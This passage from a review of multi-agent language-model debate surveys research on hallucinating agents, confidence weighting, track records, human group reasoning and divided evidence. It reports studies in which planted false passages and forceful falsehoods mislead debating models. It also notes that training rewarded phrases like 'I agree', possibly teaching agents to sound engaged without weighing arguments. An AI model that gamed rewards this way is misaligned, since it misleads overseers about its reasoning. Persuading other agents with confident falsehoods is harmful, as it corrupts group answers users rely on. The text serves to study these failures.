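A misinformed agent, like one that hallucinates confidently, is wrong without intending to deceive. But in Becker's experiment, the false belief came from a text that the other agents had not read. When a model hallucinates, copies of it have the same gaps in their knowledge and may make the same mistake. The group may then start with a wrong majority and no well-informed agents.

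*One Axis, No Brake* (2026) used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, to test groups on errors that models make without any planted passage. Groups that started mostly wrong tended to reach a wrong consensus, and on the questions that qualified for this test, a correct minority lost 71% to 100% of the time. Groups of different models answered 60% to 66% of questions correctly, while their best members scored 71% to 77% alone. Increasing the number of agents from 6 to 24 made no difference.

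Agents' hallucinations do not always coincide. The three chatbots asked to explain the abbreviation PGGB each invented a different meaning, so there was no false majority to join. In Becker's debates with several misinformed agents, the misinformed agents had all read the same passage, which pushed them towards the same error. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), when all of a model's peers gave the same wrong answer, 56.8% of its initially wrong answers changed to that one. When the peers were divided or all correct, only about 20% changed to a different wrong answer. Experiments that give several agents the same false passage may therefore exaggerate the harm from scattered hallucinations, while experiments with a single misinformed agent understate the harm from a misconception that the whole group shares.

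The planted beliefs were also weaker than a firm hallucination. The misinformed agent gave the intended wrong answer in the first turn of only 30% to 64% of the debates, so the averages include many debates in which the passage had no visible effect. On ETHICS, the share of misinformed agents giving the wrong answer fell from 53–64% in the first turn to 31–47% in the third. Many of them changed their answers, unlike the agent in the averaging example, which never changes its view and eventually brings the whole group to it.

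Newer models may be harder for a mistaken agent to sway. In Qian's opinion debates, Qwen3.8-27B's score for endorsing its initial opinion fell from 6.76 to 5.54 when its partner was told to disagree, and only to 6.26 in an ordinary debate. The model mostly kept its answer in both cases. Nobody has yet repeated Becker's experiment with frontier models. Neither Becker's nor Wynn's experiment varied how confident the mistaken agent sounded while keeping its answer the same, so they cannot separate the effect of its confidence from the effect of its wrong answer.

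## Confident falsehoods and the weighting of agents by confidence

A mistaken agent may do more harm if it sounds sure. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) tested whether a model would choose a forceful falsehood over a plainly stated truth. One copy of a model received a TruthfulQA question with its correct answer, which it explained. Another copy received a wrong answer to the same question and defended it. Neither could reply to the other. A third copy read both texts in random order, chose one, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. On one question, the true side explained that sharks can get cancer, while the false side wrote "Absolutely not" and credited sharks with a unique immune system.

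The override rate is the share of questions on which the judge chooses the false answer. Agarwal and Khanna also calculate a version that weights each verdict by the judge's confidence, c:

weighted override rate = (sum of c over the wrong verdicts) / (sum of c over all verdicts).

The value of c is the judge's rating, as a fraction of 5, multiplied by the probability that the model assigns to its chosen answer rather than the other one. A rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736. Suppose a judge gets two of ten verdicts wrong, so its plain override rate is 20%, and c is 0.6 for each correct verdict. The weighted rate is 27% if c is 0.9 for the two wrong verdicts, and 11% if c is 0.3 for them.

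The experiment tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and limited each argument to between 30 and 300 words. Most models had their lowest weighted rate at 90 to 120 words. With longer arguments, the rate climbed again for Mistral 7B, rose mildly for Granite 3.2 8B and a small Llama model, and stayed comparatively low for Phi-4 14B. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short arguments contain too little detail to tell truth from falsehood, and that long ones leave more room for rhetoric. The judges usually rated themselves less confident when they were wrong. Phi-4 was an exception, so its confidence rating was little help in spotting its errors.

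These results do not show that confidence caused the errors, because the two sides had different instructions. The side arguing for the true answer had to stay neutral and avoid persuasion, while the side arguing for the false answer had to be forceful and emotional and admit no doubt. Separating the effect of tone from that of truth would require two more conditions, one with a forceful argument for the true answer and one with a neutral argument for the false answer. The judge may also have chosen some of the false answers without reading either argument, because they are common misconceptions.

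*CRAwDAD* (2025) reports debates on causal reasoning between Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. Both models were more likely to change their answer when the opponent stated higher confidence, although they may have been responding to better arguments rather than to the stated confidence. Debate can still reverse confident errors. In 577 cases, it corrected a wrong answer that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence, but this count alone does not show how often such errors are corrected.

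### Confidence that rises during a debate

Stated confidence would be more useful to a group if it fell when an agent met a good objection. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, argue policy motions in 60 debates. After each of its three speeches, a debater privately stated its probability of winning. The average rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the closing speeches.

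Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' stated probabilities of winning should add up to about 100%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended above 75%. Even well-calibrated debaters could sometimes both be optimistic, because they stated their figures before seeing the opponent's latest speech. But half of all sides win, so calibrated debaters must average 50%, and these models ended 33 points above that.

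A low opinion of the opponent does not fully explain the overconfidence. When models debated copies of themselves, and the instructions described the opponent as equally capable, their average confidence in winning still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Showing each side the other's confidence made almost no difference. When the instructions put the chance of winning at exactly 50%, the average started at 50.0% and rose to 57.1%, and no debate ended with both sides above 75%.

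Policy motions have no correct answer, and the probability of winning a debate differs from the probability of being right. But the results suggest that arguing for a position raises a model's confidence in it, whatever the other side says. A system that weights agents by confidence should therefore record their confidence before the debate begins.

### Confidence measured from token probabilities

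A system can also estimate an agent's confidence without asking it, from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *The Confident Liar*, tested this in debates about student essays. One GPT-4o-mini agent (the advocate) argued for an essay's strengths, another (the critic) criticised that argument, and GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning of both. The correlation between token probabilities and grades averaged 0.34 for the advocate and 0.18 for the critic. Token probabilities also helped to detect severe failures, such as invented evidence. Using them to rank a failed response against a sound one gave the correct order 80% of the time for the advocate and 63% for the critic, against 50% by chance.

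These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried many ways of summarising the probabilities and reported the best one for each comparison. In a companion paper, *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026), the first few tokens usually gave the best prediction, but for advocates in one of the two essay sets, the median over the whole response did better on most measures. The grades are also another model's ratings of the reasoning, which may not match whether it is correct.

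The weaker result for critics matters most for debate, because a group depends on critics to expose confident hallucinations. The critic's token probabilities were also about 0.05 lower than the advocate's through the middle of a response. A system that weighted agents by token probability might therefore discount criticism in general, including correct objections.

### Passing confidence on to other agents

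The obvious fix is to give confident agents more influence than unsure ones. Chen and colleagues (2023) tried this with ReConcile, in which agents told one another how confident they were. *DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024) describes the gains from this as marginal. It instead measures confidence from token probabilities and tests two ways of passing it on. The first puts a score from 1 to 10 next to each agent's answer. The second adjusts the reading agent's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token affects the next one, so that text from confident agents counts for more.

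Three copies of Mistral 7B debated for three rounds. Ordinary debate averaged 53.2% accuracy over five tests. Giving the agents confidence scores as text raised this to at most 53.8%, and adjusting their attention by confidence raised it to at most 55.1%. Yoffe and colleagues then replaced the measured confidence with artificial scores that were high for every correct answer and low for every wrong one. Accuracy reached 66.8% with adjusted attention but only 56.8% with written scores, so the agents made little use of the written scores even when these identified the correct answer. Better measurements of confidence are therefore not enough if agents read them as text and have not been trained to use them.

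Yoa and colleagues use token probabilities to decide when to hold a debate. A leading agent first answers alone and consults another agent only if the token probabilities of its answer suggest uncertainty. This keeps the amount of computation close to that of a single agent. The method assumes that accuracy falls as measured uncertainty rises, and Yoa and colleagues present data to support this. But a confident hallucination doesn't trigger a debate, so no other agent checks it.

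### A proof that informative confidence helps

Zhu and colleagues prove that weighting by confidence can make debate drift towards the right answer. They start from the counting model, in which the expected belief in the right answer stays constant. Instead of adding one to an answer's weight, an agent now adds the confidence w that came with the answer, a number between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that an agent is right, the condition is

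E[w × 1(right)] / E[w] ≥ p,

where E is the expected value and 1(right) equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The left side is the share of all stated confidence that goes to right answers. It has to be at least as large as the share of answers that are right, and sometimes larger. If the agents are also identical and all read one another, the theorem says that the expected belief in the right answer never falls and sometimes rises.

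The three agents in the earlier example start with weights of 2 and 1, and each is right with probability 2/3. If they state a confidence of 0.9 when right and 0.6 when wrong, right answers get 75% of the confidence. One round then raises the expected belief from 0.667 to 0.699 and the accuracy of a vote from 0.741 to 0.770. If they instead state 0.6 when right and 0.9 when wrong, right answers get only 57% of the confidence, and the expected belief falls to 0.633 and the vote's accuracy to 0.684.

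One step in the proof treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages, which is not valid in general. The result still holds under a somewhat stronger condition, that an agent's chance of being right never falls as its stated confidence rises.

Agents can meet the condition even if their confidence levels are inaccurate. For example, they can overstate their confidence by the same factor on every answer, because right answers then keep the same share of the total confidence. But agents that are most confident in their misconceptions violate the condition, and debate then moves the group towards the error.

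Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to give more informative confidence scores. The reward was proportional to log w for a right answer and log(1 − w) for a wrong one, where w is the model's stated confidence. Under this rule, a model earns the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. They then rewarded correct answers in debates to teach the agents to use one another's confidence scores. On hard questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 22 to 15 points for Qwen and from 26 to 17 for Llama.

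During training, the agents began to ignore the discussion and write only a final answer. To counter this, the researchers rewarded expressions such as "I agree" and "convinced", which may have taught the agents to sound engaged without weighing the arguments.

The trained agents debated on six benchmarks and two subsets of one of them. They beat a majority vote in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test, by up to 6.2 points. But the vote used models without this training and took less computation. A better control is a debate between agents that had learned to choose among answers without using confidence. When both groups started from deliberately diverse answers, the agents that used confidence did better in 15 of 16 cases, by 1.6 points on average. The experiments did not include a vote weighted by the trained agents' confidence, so they cannot show how much the discussion itself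 contributed.

An example in the paper shows that an argument can persuade another agent even when the agent making it states low confidence. The question was which phase the Moon is in if it sets at noon. Two agents answered waning crescent, with confidence 2 and 3 out of 10, and two answered full moon, both with confidence 3. The fifth gave the correct answer, third quarter, with confidence 2. Summing the confidence scores for each answer would have selected full moon. But after reading the others' reasoning, one of the agents that had chosen full moon switched to third quarter and raised its confidence to 8.

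### How much one confident agent should count

In the update that Zhu and colleagues analyse, no agent can count for more than one full vote. Probability theory gives a stronger rule for cases with two equally likely answers and agents whose errors are independent. By Bayes' rule, an agent that is right with probability p multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by p / (1 − p). Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the best weight for an agent's vote is its log-odds,

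ln(p / (1 − p)).

An agent that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, since its answer carries no information.

Suppose two agents give the right answer with confidence 0.6, and a third gives the wrong answer with confidence 0.95. The combined answer depends on the weighting rule.

| Weighting rule | Weight for the right answer | Weight for the wrong answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per agent | 2 | 1 | Right |
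| Stated confidence | 1.20 | 0.95 | Right |
| Log-odds of stated confidence | 0.81 | 2.94 | Wrong |
| Log-odds, if the third agent is really right 55% of the time | 0.81 | 0.20 | Right |

The wrong answer wins in the third row, but the rule is sound if the stated figures are accurate. An agent that is right 95% of the time should outweigh two that are right 60% of the time, and following it would be correct in 89% of such disagreements. If the third agent claims 95% but is right only 55% of the time, its weight should be 0.20, and the other two should win. It should outweigh them only if its actual accuracy is above 69%.

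Log-odds weights therefore depend heavily on calibration. They also have no upper limit, so one agent that states 0.95 outweighs seven that state 0.6, and one that states 0.99 outweighs eleven. Weighting by plain confidence limits the influence of any one confident agent, whether it is hallucinating or has good reason to be sure.

Exaggerated confidence does less harm if all agents exaggerate by the same factor. If every agent's log-odds are twice as large as they should be, all the weights double and the same answer wins, although the group's reported certainty is too high. The group is more likely to choose a wrong answer when some agents exaggerate more than others. In Sánchez's chart-reading quiz, Google's model was more confident than Anthropic's but less accurate. Log-odds roughly illustrate the effect. Those of average stated confidence are 3.9 for Google's model and 2.1 for Anthropic's,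 while those of accuracy are 1.7 and 3.5. Weighting by stated confidence would give Google's model almost twice as much influence as Anthropic's, when it should have about half as much.

The formula can also mislead even when the agents are perfectly calibrated, because it assumes their errors are independent. If two agents repeat the same mistake, adding their log-odds counts one piece of bad evidence twice.

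### Track records instead of stated confidence

An agent's past results may be a better guide to whether it is right than its own estimate. Batra and colleagues tested how strongly models respond to descriptions of a peer's status and track record. Each model saw an answer it had supposedly given, then a message from a peer arguing for a different one. The prompt described the peer as either a tenured professor in the field or a member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table shows how much each change in the description multiplied the model's odds of choosing the peer's answer over its own.

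| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor instead of member of the public | 1.08 | 1.01 | 2.21 |
| Strong record instead of poor record | 1.75 | 2.40 | 6.72 |
| Professor with a poor record instead of no description | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

Track record had more effect than professional status in all three models, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. It is harder to say whether the effects are large enough, because the prompt included no figures for "strong" and "poor". If a strong record meant being right 90% of the time and a poor one 50%, the proper multiplier would be 9, which is more than any of the models showed.

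This experiment used invented records that the models could not check. An agent can claim a good record as easily as it can claim high confidence, so the system has to keep the records itself.

In *Remember and Reweight*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this. Three copies of a model debate each other, with access to a memory of past debates whose correct answers are known. For each message, the system finds similar past debates and calculates how often similar answers by the same agent were right. It labels the message "high confidence" if the result is above 0.55 and "low confidence" if it is below 0.45. The agents also see the past debates.

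With Qwen2.5-7B, this method averaged 60.7% over four tests, compared with 57.1% for ordinary debate and 59.3% for a vote with the same sampling budget. Removing the confidence labels lowered average accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points across three small models. The labels made more difference when the majority started out wrong. On engineering questions of this kind, agents with the right answer switched to a wrong one 41% of the time without labels and 26% with them. On economics questions, the labels did not reduce such switches, but wrong agents corrected themselves more than twice as often as they did without labels.

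Jin and colleagues explain the benefit using Estornell and Liu's theory, in which ten similar responses can favour a wrong concept by 1,024 to 1. Giving each response half its usual weight would reduce the ratio to 32 to 1. The small gains from written scores in DebUnc suggest that written labels may not have such a precise effect. Because the agents are copies of one model, their records mainly show which kinds of answers have tended to be right on similar questions and cannot identify a more competent agent.

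A track record could in principle replace stated confidence, because it estimates the accuracy that the log-odds formula needs. With 100 graded answers, the margin of error for an agent that is right 55% of the time is about 10 percentage points. That is enough to show that the third agent in the example is below the 69% accuracy it would need to prevail. With ten graded answers, the margin is about 30 points, which is too wide to show this.

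However, weighting an agent by its overall record gives it the same weight on every question, even though it may know some subjects much better than others. Its stated confidence can help identify the questions it is more likely to get right. A system can use both by recording how often each agent is right at each level of stated confidence. The third agent's 95% would then count as 55%, while another agent's 95% might count in full.

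This correction requires graded answers to questions similar to the new one. These exist for exam questions and for code that a program can test, but often not for the questions people most want a debate to settle. Jin and colleagues also warn that a memory built from mistaken debates could reinforce a wrong consensus.

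## Human groups on a logic puzzle and on a task with scattered evidence

Psychologists have found that group discussion gives opposite results on two classic tasks. On a short logic puzzle, one person with the right answer can often convince the whole group. When each member holds a different piece of the evidence, groups often agree on a wrong answer, even though their combined evidence is enough to find the right one.

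### The four-card puzzle

Peter Wason published his selection task in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and the question is which cards a person must turn over to check it. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose E and 4, but the 4 cannot break the rule, because even numbers may also go with consonants.

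*Reasoning as a social competence*, an essay by the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, reports that only about 10% of people solve the standard version of the puzzle alone. In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil had people discuss it in small groups. Between 70% and 80% of the participants solved it, compared with 10% to 20% of people working alone, according to *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014). Two later studies found smaller gains, from 9% to 50% and from 20% to 63%.

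A majority vote could not have produced these results. If each person has a 10% to 20% chance of being right, more than half of a group of five are right only 1% to 6% of the time. But at least one of the five is right 41% to 67% of the time, so a group could do nearly as well as Moshman and Geil's groups if a single solver always convinced the others.

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin called this pattern "truth wins". It applies to problems whose answers people can demonstrate within a shared system such as arithmetic or logic. He and Alan Ellis set out the conditions for this in 1986. The group must agree on the system and have enough information to solve the problem. The member with the right answer needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it, and the others must be able to recognise a correct demonstration.

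People do not always meet these conditions, even on Wason's cards. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, analysed 100 groups that had discussed the puzzle in written messages. Members' average accuracy rose in 41% of the groups and fell in 4%. By the strictest count, only 24% of the groups ended in full agreement, 11% on the right cards and 13% on wrong ones. About a fifth of the participants never posted a message, so they could not demonstrate an answer to the others.

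### Arguments or confidence

A member who has solved the puzzle may also sound more confident than the others, so groups could reach the correct answer because they follow confident people. Trouche and his co-authors ran four experiments to separate the two explanations.

In the first, 42 students solved short problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the student has to find the price of the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but many people say 10. Each student then read a printed argument by an earlier participant, with no sign of who that person was or how sure they had been. Students changed their minds in 18 of the 40 cases where they were wrong and read an argument for the right answer, and in none of the 35 cases where they were right and read an argument for the wrong answer.

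The second experiment used a harder puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people answer that it is impossible to tell, because Linda's status is unknown. The correct answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she is not, Paul is looking at her. Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 39% changed it after reading one correct argument. Confidence made little difference, since 42% of the more confident half changed their minds and 36% of the less confident half did. When the researchers altered the puzzle so that the same argument was no longer valid, it persuaded only one of 26 people who had the right answer.

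In the third experiment, students discussed this puzzle face to face in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In all 11 groups where someone had solved it beforehand, the group adopted that answer, including five where one person had to convince everyone else. In four of the 11, the most confident member had started with a wrong answer. Three more groups found the answer although every member had started wrong. The 11 do not include a group that the researchers excluded, which had a member with the right answer but decided that "married" and "not married" do not cover every case.

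In the fourth experiment, groups of ten-year-olds discussed three arithmetic problems. On two of them, when the most confident child was wrong, the group still reached the right answer in 11 of 12 cases. On the third, about a stamp collector who buys and sells the same stamp several times, such groups reached the right answer in only four of seven cases. Trouche and colleagues suggest that children who understood the problem found it hard to contradict a confident classmate. They also cite an older study by Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek, in which pairs of adults solved easy mathematical problems. The pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer in all 24 cases where it was right and in seven of the 12 where it was wrong.

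A confident person who is wrong can therefore be persuaded if someone else can show the error in a sentence or two. The others also have to hear the reasons. In Claidière, Trouche and Mercier's *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, a counterintuitive right answer spread through large groups whose members could argue, but spread little or not at all when members could only show each other their answers. Agents that only count answers, as in the model of Choi and colleagues, resemble the groups that could not argue.

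### For and against deliberation

Mercier and Sperber explain such results with their argumentative theory of reasoning. In their view, people reason mainly to convince others and to evaluate others' arguments. They look for arguments for their own side and accept weak ones, but they judge other people's arguments more strictly. Someone thinking alone therefore tends to find support for a first guess, while in a group that disagrees, somebody else looks for the flaw. Mercier concludes in a review of the theory that more conflict between opinions leads to better outcomes, because people then evaluate arguments more and produce them less.

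The philosopher Miriam Solomon and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein both argued in 2006 that it is often better to collect people's judgments independently and combine them. Solomon argues that pressure to agree suppresses relevant data, because dissenters often hold evidence that others lack, and the group loses it when they give way. She thinks a group should value dissent for this evidence, whether or not it starts a good discussion. Sunstein argues that groups amplify errors their members already share, follow those who speak early and dwell on what everyone knows. His law of group polarization, as Shin (2026) summarises it in *The Reasoning Trap*, holds that deliberation tends to move a group further in the direction it already leaned. Experiments by Jan Lorenz and colleagues in 2011 also support keeping judgments independent. When people saw each other's numerical estimates, the estimates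 became more alike without becoming more accurate.

Defenders of deliberation can reply that Lorenz's participants saw only numbers, not reasons, so the experiment tests social influence rather than argument. They can also explain polarization, since when like-minded people talk, everyone argues for the same side and nobody has a motive to look for flaws. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* therefore limits the case for deliberation to groups whose members have common incentives but disagree.

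This reply concedes a good deal, since it makes the value of discussion depend on who takes part. But independent aggregation has a similar weakness. On the puzzle about Linda, 78% of the students were wrong at first, so a vote would have chosen the wrong answer in most groups. The dispute is partly about different kinds of question. An argument can settle a logic puzzle, but it can't show which estimate is right when nobody in the group has measured the quantity. In that case, a persuasive speaker can make a good average worse.

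### Language models on the card puzzle

Shao replayed the 100 human groups with language models, giving each agent the answer that one participant had chosen before the discussion. Without this step, the agents could have solved the puzzle far more often than people do. Most runs used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in either its ordinary chat mode or a mode that reasons at length before answering. Because the original puzzle is famous, Shao also tested a logically identical version that replaced the letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle. The table gives the percentage of groups that ended in full agreement.

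| Groups | Agreed on the right cards | Agreed on wrong cards |
|---|---|---|
| People, original puzzle | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek, chat mode, original | 54.0 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek, reasoning mode, original | 84.0 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, original | 23.7 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek, chat mode, reworded | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek, reasoning mode, reworded | 24.7 | 74.0 |

The human figures are low partly because some participants wrote nothing. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone wrote something, 51% agreed, compared with 85% of the chat-mode groups and 96% of the reasoning-mode groups that replayed them.

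In reasoning mode, the correct answer seemed to prevail on the original puzzle. On the reworded one, the same model nearly always either agreed unanimously on a wrong answer or avoided doing so by luck, with three wrong agreements for every right one. Familiarity with the published answer may explain the difference, but the new wording also made the rule less natural, so some of the drop may reflect a harder puzzle. The level of agreement was no guide to accuracy, since it stayed above 95% on both versions.

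Much of this agreement arose without discussion. When Shao hid the other agents' messages on the original puzzle, 91% of reasoning-mode groups still agreed, because copies of one model reasoned to the same cards. In chat mode, hiding the messages reduced agreement from 87% to 31%, so most of the agreement there depended on the messages.

### The hidden profile

In Wason's task, everyone can see all four cards. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus designed a contrasting task, now called a hidden profile, in which each group member knows some facts that the whole group shares and some that nobody else knows. The shared facts favour a wrong option, and only the combined facts reveal the right one.

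For example, suppose a hiring panel of three is choosing between Ben and Ana. Ben has three strengths, and all three panellists know them. Ana has six, but each panellist knows a different two. Each panellist therefore counts three strengths for Ben and two for Ana, so all three prefer Ben before anyone speaks. If they pooled what they know, Ana would win six to three. Each panellist has drawn the right conclusion from the facts they have, and none is careless or overconfident.

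A majority vote is useless here because it always returns Ben. Discussion could help, but panellists who already agree have little reason to go through their notes. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod, which found that groups spent much more of their discussion on information members shared than on information only one of them had. Groups with scattered information were also less likely to find the right solution than groups whose members all had the full information. Hidden profiles thus support Sunstein's complaint about deliberation but not his alternative to it.

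*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) turns the design into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for language models. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate during a disaster. All of them know that West City and East Town have good shelter, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows something the others don't. The first knows that the river level is just below the bridge to West City, the second that a dam is about to release water, the third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

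On three such tasks, people were right 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% after it, while people who received all the facts at the start were right 60.4% of the time. For GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, the figures were 0.8%, 23.3% and 73.3%. Discussion closed about half of the gap between the first and last figures for people, and about a third for the model.

Across the full benchmark and 15 models, groups averaged 30.1% after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. Scores before discussion were low by design. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those that it usually failed with partial facts and usually solved with all of them. But discussion helped little. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67.1% after discussion and 98.1% alone with all the facts, while GPT-5 Nano did not improve at all. Models that reasoned better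 alone did not reliably do better in groups.

The agents could use the facts once they had them. On 18 of the tasks, the researchers made every agent state everything it knew in its first message, and accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Instructing agents to share all information was less effective, bringing GPT-4.1 to only 46.7% on the three test tasks. Accuracy peaked at 15 rounds and fell at 20, so longer discussion did not solve the problem either. Groups of three agents gained 35 points from discussion and groups of seven gained under one point, though the tasks also differed between group sizes.

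Instructing one of four agents to be adversarial raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Mercier's case for conflict concerns people who actually hold different views, and an agent told to object may have no new facts to offer. A better remedy was to hold two rounds before the group decided, in which each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. This brought accuracy on the 18 tasks to 80.0% for GPT-4.1 and 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

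### Why talk cannot add evidence

The two tasks differ in what a message can contain. Information theory makes this precise with mutual information, I(Y; X), which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is zero when X and Y are independent. The data processing inequality states that if Z is produced from X alone, with no other access to Y, then Z contains no more information about Y than X does. Z may still be easier to use, just as a photocopy of a blurred photograph may be easier to handle even though it adds no detail.

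The proof takes two lines. The information that X and Z together carry about Y does not depend on the order in which one counts them, so

I(Y; X) + I(Y; Z | X) = I(Y; Z) + I(Y; X | Z),

where the bar means "given that one already knows". Since Z comes from X alone, it adds nothing for someone who knows X, and the second term is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so I(Y; X) is at least as large as I(Y; Z).

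Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applies this to debate. Let Y be the correct answer, S the material that all agents receive, X₁ to X_K the evidence that each of the K agents holds privately, and H the full transcript. The agents write the transcript using only S, their private evidence and some randomness, so

I(Y; H | S) ≤ I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | S).

If all agents see the same evidence, the right side is zero, and so is the left. An ideal reader of the question and the transcript could then do no better than an ideal reader of the question alone. With private evidence, the right side can be positive even when no single piece is useful alone. For example, if three agents each see one coin and the question is whether the number of heads is odd, they need all three coins to answer it, because any two reveal nothing about the answer.

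In a related result, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-agent decision making* that neither a vote nor a debate can be more informative than all the agents' private evidence combined, whatever decision the agents might base on their answers. This limit is the same for both methods, so the result does not show which comes closer to it.

Shin makes a stronger claim, that each round of debate can only lose information about the evidence. The argument treats a debate as a chain in which the evidence produces the first answers, the first answers produce the second, and so on. This assumes that agents see the evidence only at the start, and after that see only each other's output. But agents usually receive the question again in every round, and Shin agrees that the theorem does not apply when they see the evidence again. The theorem fits systems that pass along summaries. In one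 of Shin's fact-checking experiments, a debate protocol kept 88% of the accuracy of an answer given without debate, while a score for how well the evidence supported the reasoning fell by 43%.

### What a limited reasoner can still gain

These theorems are about ideal readers, who draw every conclusion that their evidence allows. An ideal reader of Wason's puzzle knows at once which cards to turn, so a colleague's explanation adds no information in the theorems' sense, although real students needed the explanation.

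Sajjadi Mohammadabadi qualifies his own theorem by noting that a model with limited computation often improves when it works longer on the same material, and that debate is one way to use the extra computation. The inequality therefore does not show that debate is worse than a vote that uses as much computation. Only experiments can settle that, and in the equal-budget tests the two methods had similar results.

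"Truth wins" is thus compatible with the data processing inequality. A good argument helps others see what follows from evidence they already have, but it cannot help a group in which no one has the decisive fact. For example, copies of a model cannot recover a date by debating if the model never learned it.

### Giving agents different evidence

If shared evidence limits debate, designers can give the agents different evidence, but the agents then have to share the right information. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give an example that works like the two coins of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and the other knows which one the shop delivered. They can't work out whether the two match by exchanging probabilities, but they can by exchanging the connector types. On 60 tasks of this kind with several product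 features, the best combination of exact probabilities gave 44 right answers, while a model that received the facts got all 60 right.

In some other cases, agents need to share only their probabilities. When three agents each read a separate noisy sensor on the same machine, and the sensors err independently, a formula can recover the ideal joint estimate from those probabilities alone. Chu and Shen also found that it can help for one agent to request information before the other sends any. One agent held a long table of repair decisions, and another knew which entry mattered. With short messages, the pair was right in 74 of 100 cases when the table's holder had to send entries without knowing which one mattered, and in all 100 when the other agent first named the entry it needed.

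Most groups do not communicate so well unaided. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama 3.1 8B a hidden profile with four options. All five saw four criteria that favoured a decoy, and each also saw two of six criteria that favoured the right option. The debaters were right 18.2% of the time, compared with 7.7% for a vote among agents with the same partial views, 25% for random guessing and 92.5% for one copy that saw everything. Only 6% of the tasks had every agent mention all of its private criteria. The debaters also did worse than agents that received irrelevant messages from other tasks, which were right 24.8% of the time. When all five agents named the decoy, an agent abandoned it in 4% of cases in a real debate and in 63% with irrelevant messages, so the real messages mainly kept the group on the wrong answer.

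Some agents may have doubts that they do not voice. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) uses a hiring panel much like Ana and Ben's and asks each agent separately for a public and a private answer. It found that discussion helped less when agents kept their disagreement private. This gives researchers a way to measure the problem Solomon worried about, since a withheld objection may be the only sign that someone holds a different fact.

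Dividing evidence on purpose has worked better in forecasting. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) had agents estimate probabilities for 250 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market. Every agent received the half of the documents that best matched the question, and each remaining document went to only one agent. The agents then exchanged arguments and the documents they cited, but not probabilities. The system averaged their estimates and moved the result towards a fixed lower estimate to correct for overconfidence. Its Brier score, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome, was 13% better than that of the strongest of nine other methods. On 231 questions from another benchmark, the improvement was 18%. The second result is a fairer test, because the researchers had set the correction using the first set of questions.

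Most of the gain disappeared when every agent received every document. This is surprising at first, because an ideal reader never does worse with more evidence. The explanation again lies in the limits of real readers. Agents with identical files can all fix on the same misleading document, while an agent that has not been through the same pile may read the question differently. In the researchers' simplified model, each agent's error is a mixture of a shared part, with weight ρ, and a private part. If both parts vary equally, the correlation between two agents' errors is

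ρ² / (ρ² + (1 − ρ)²),

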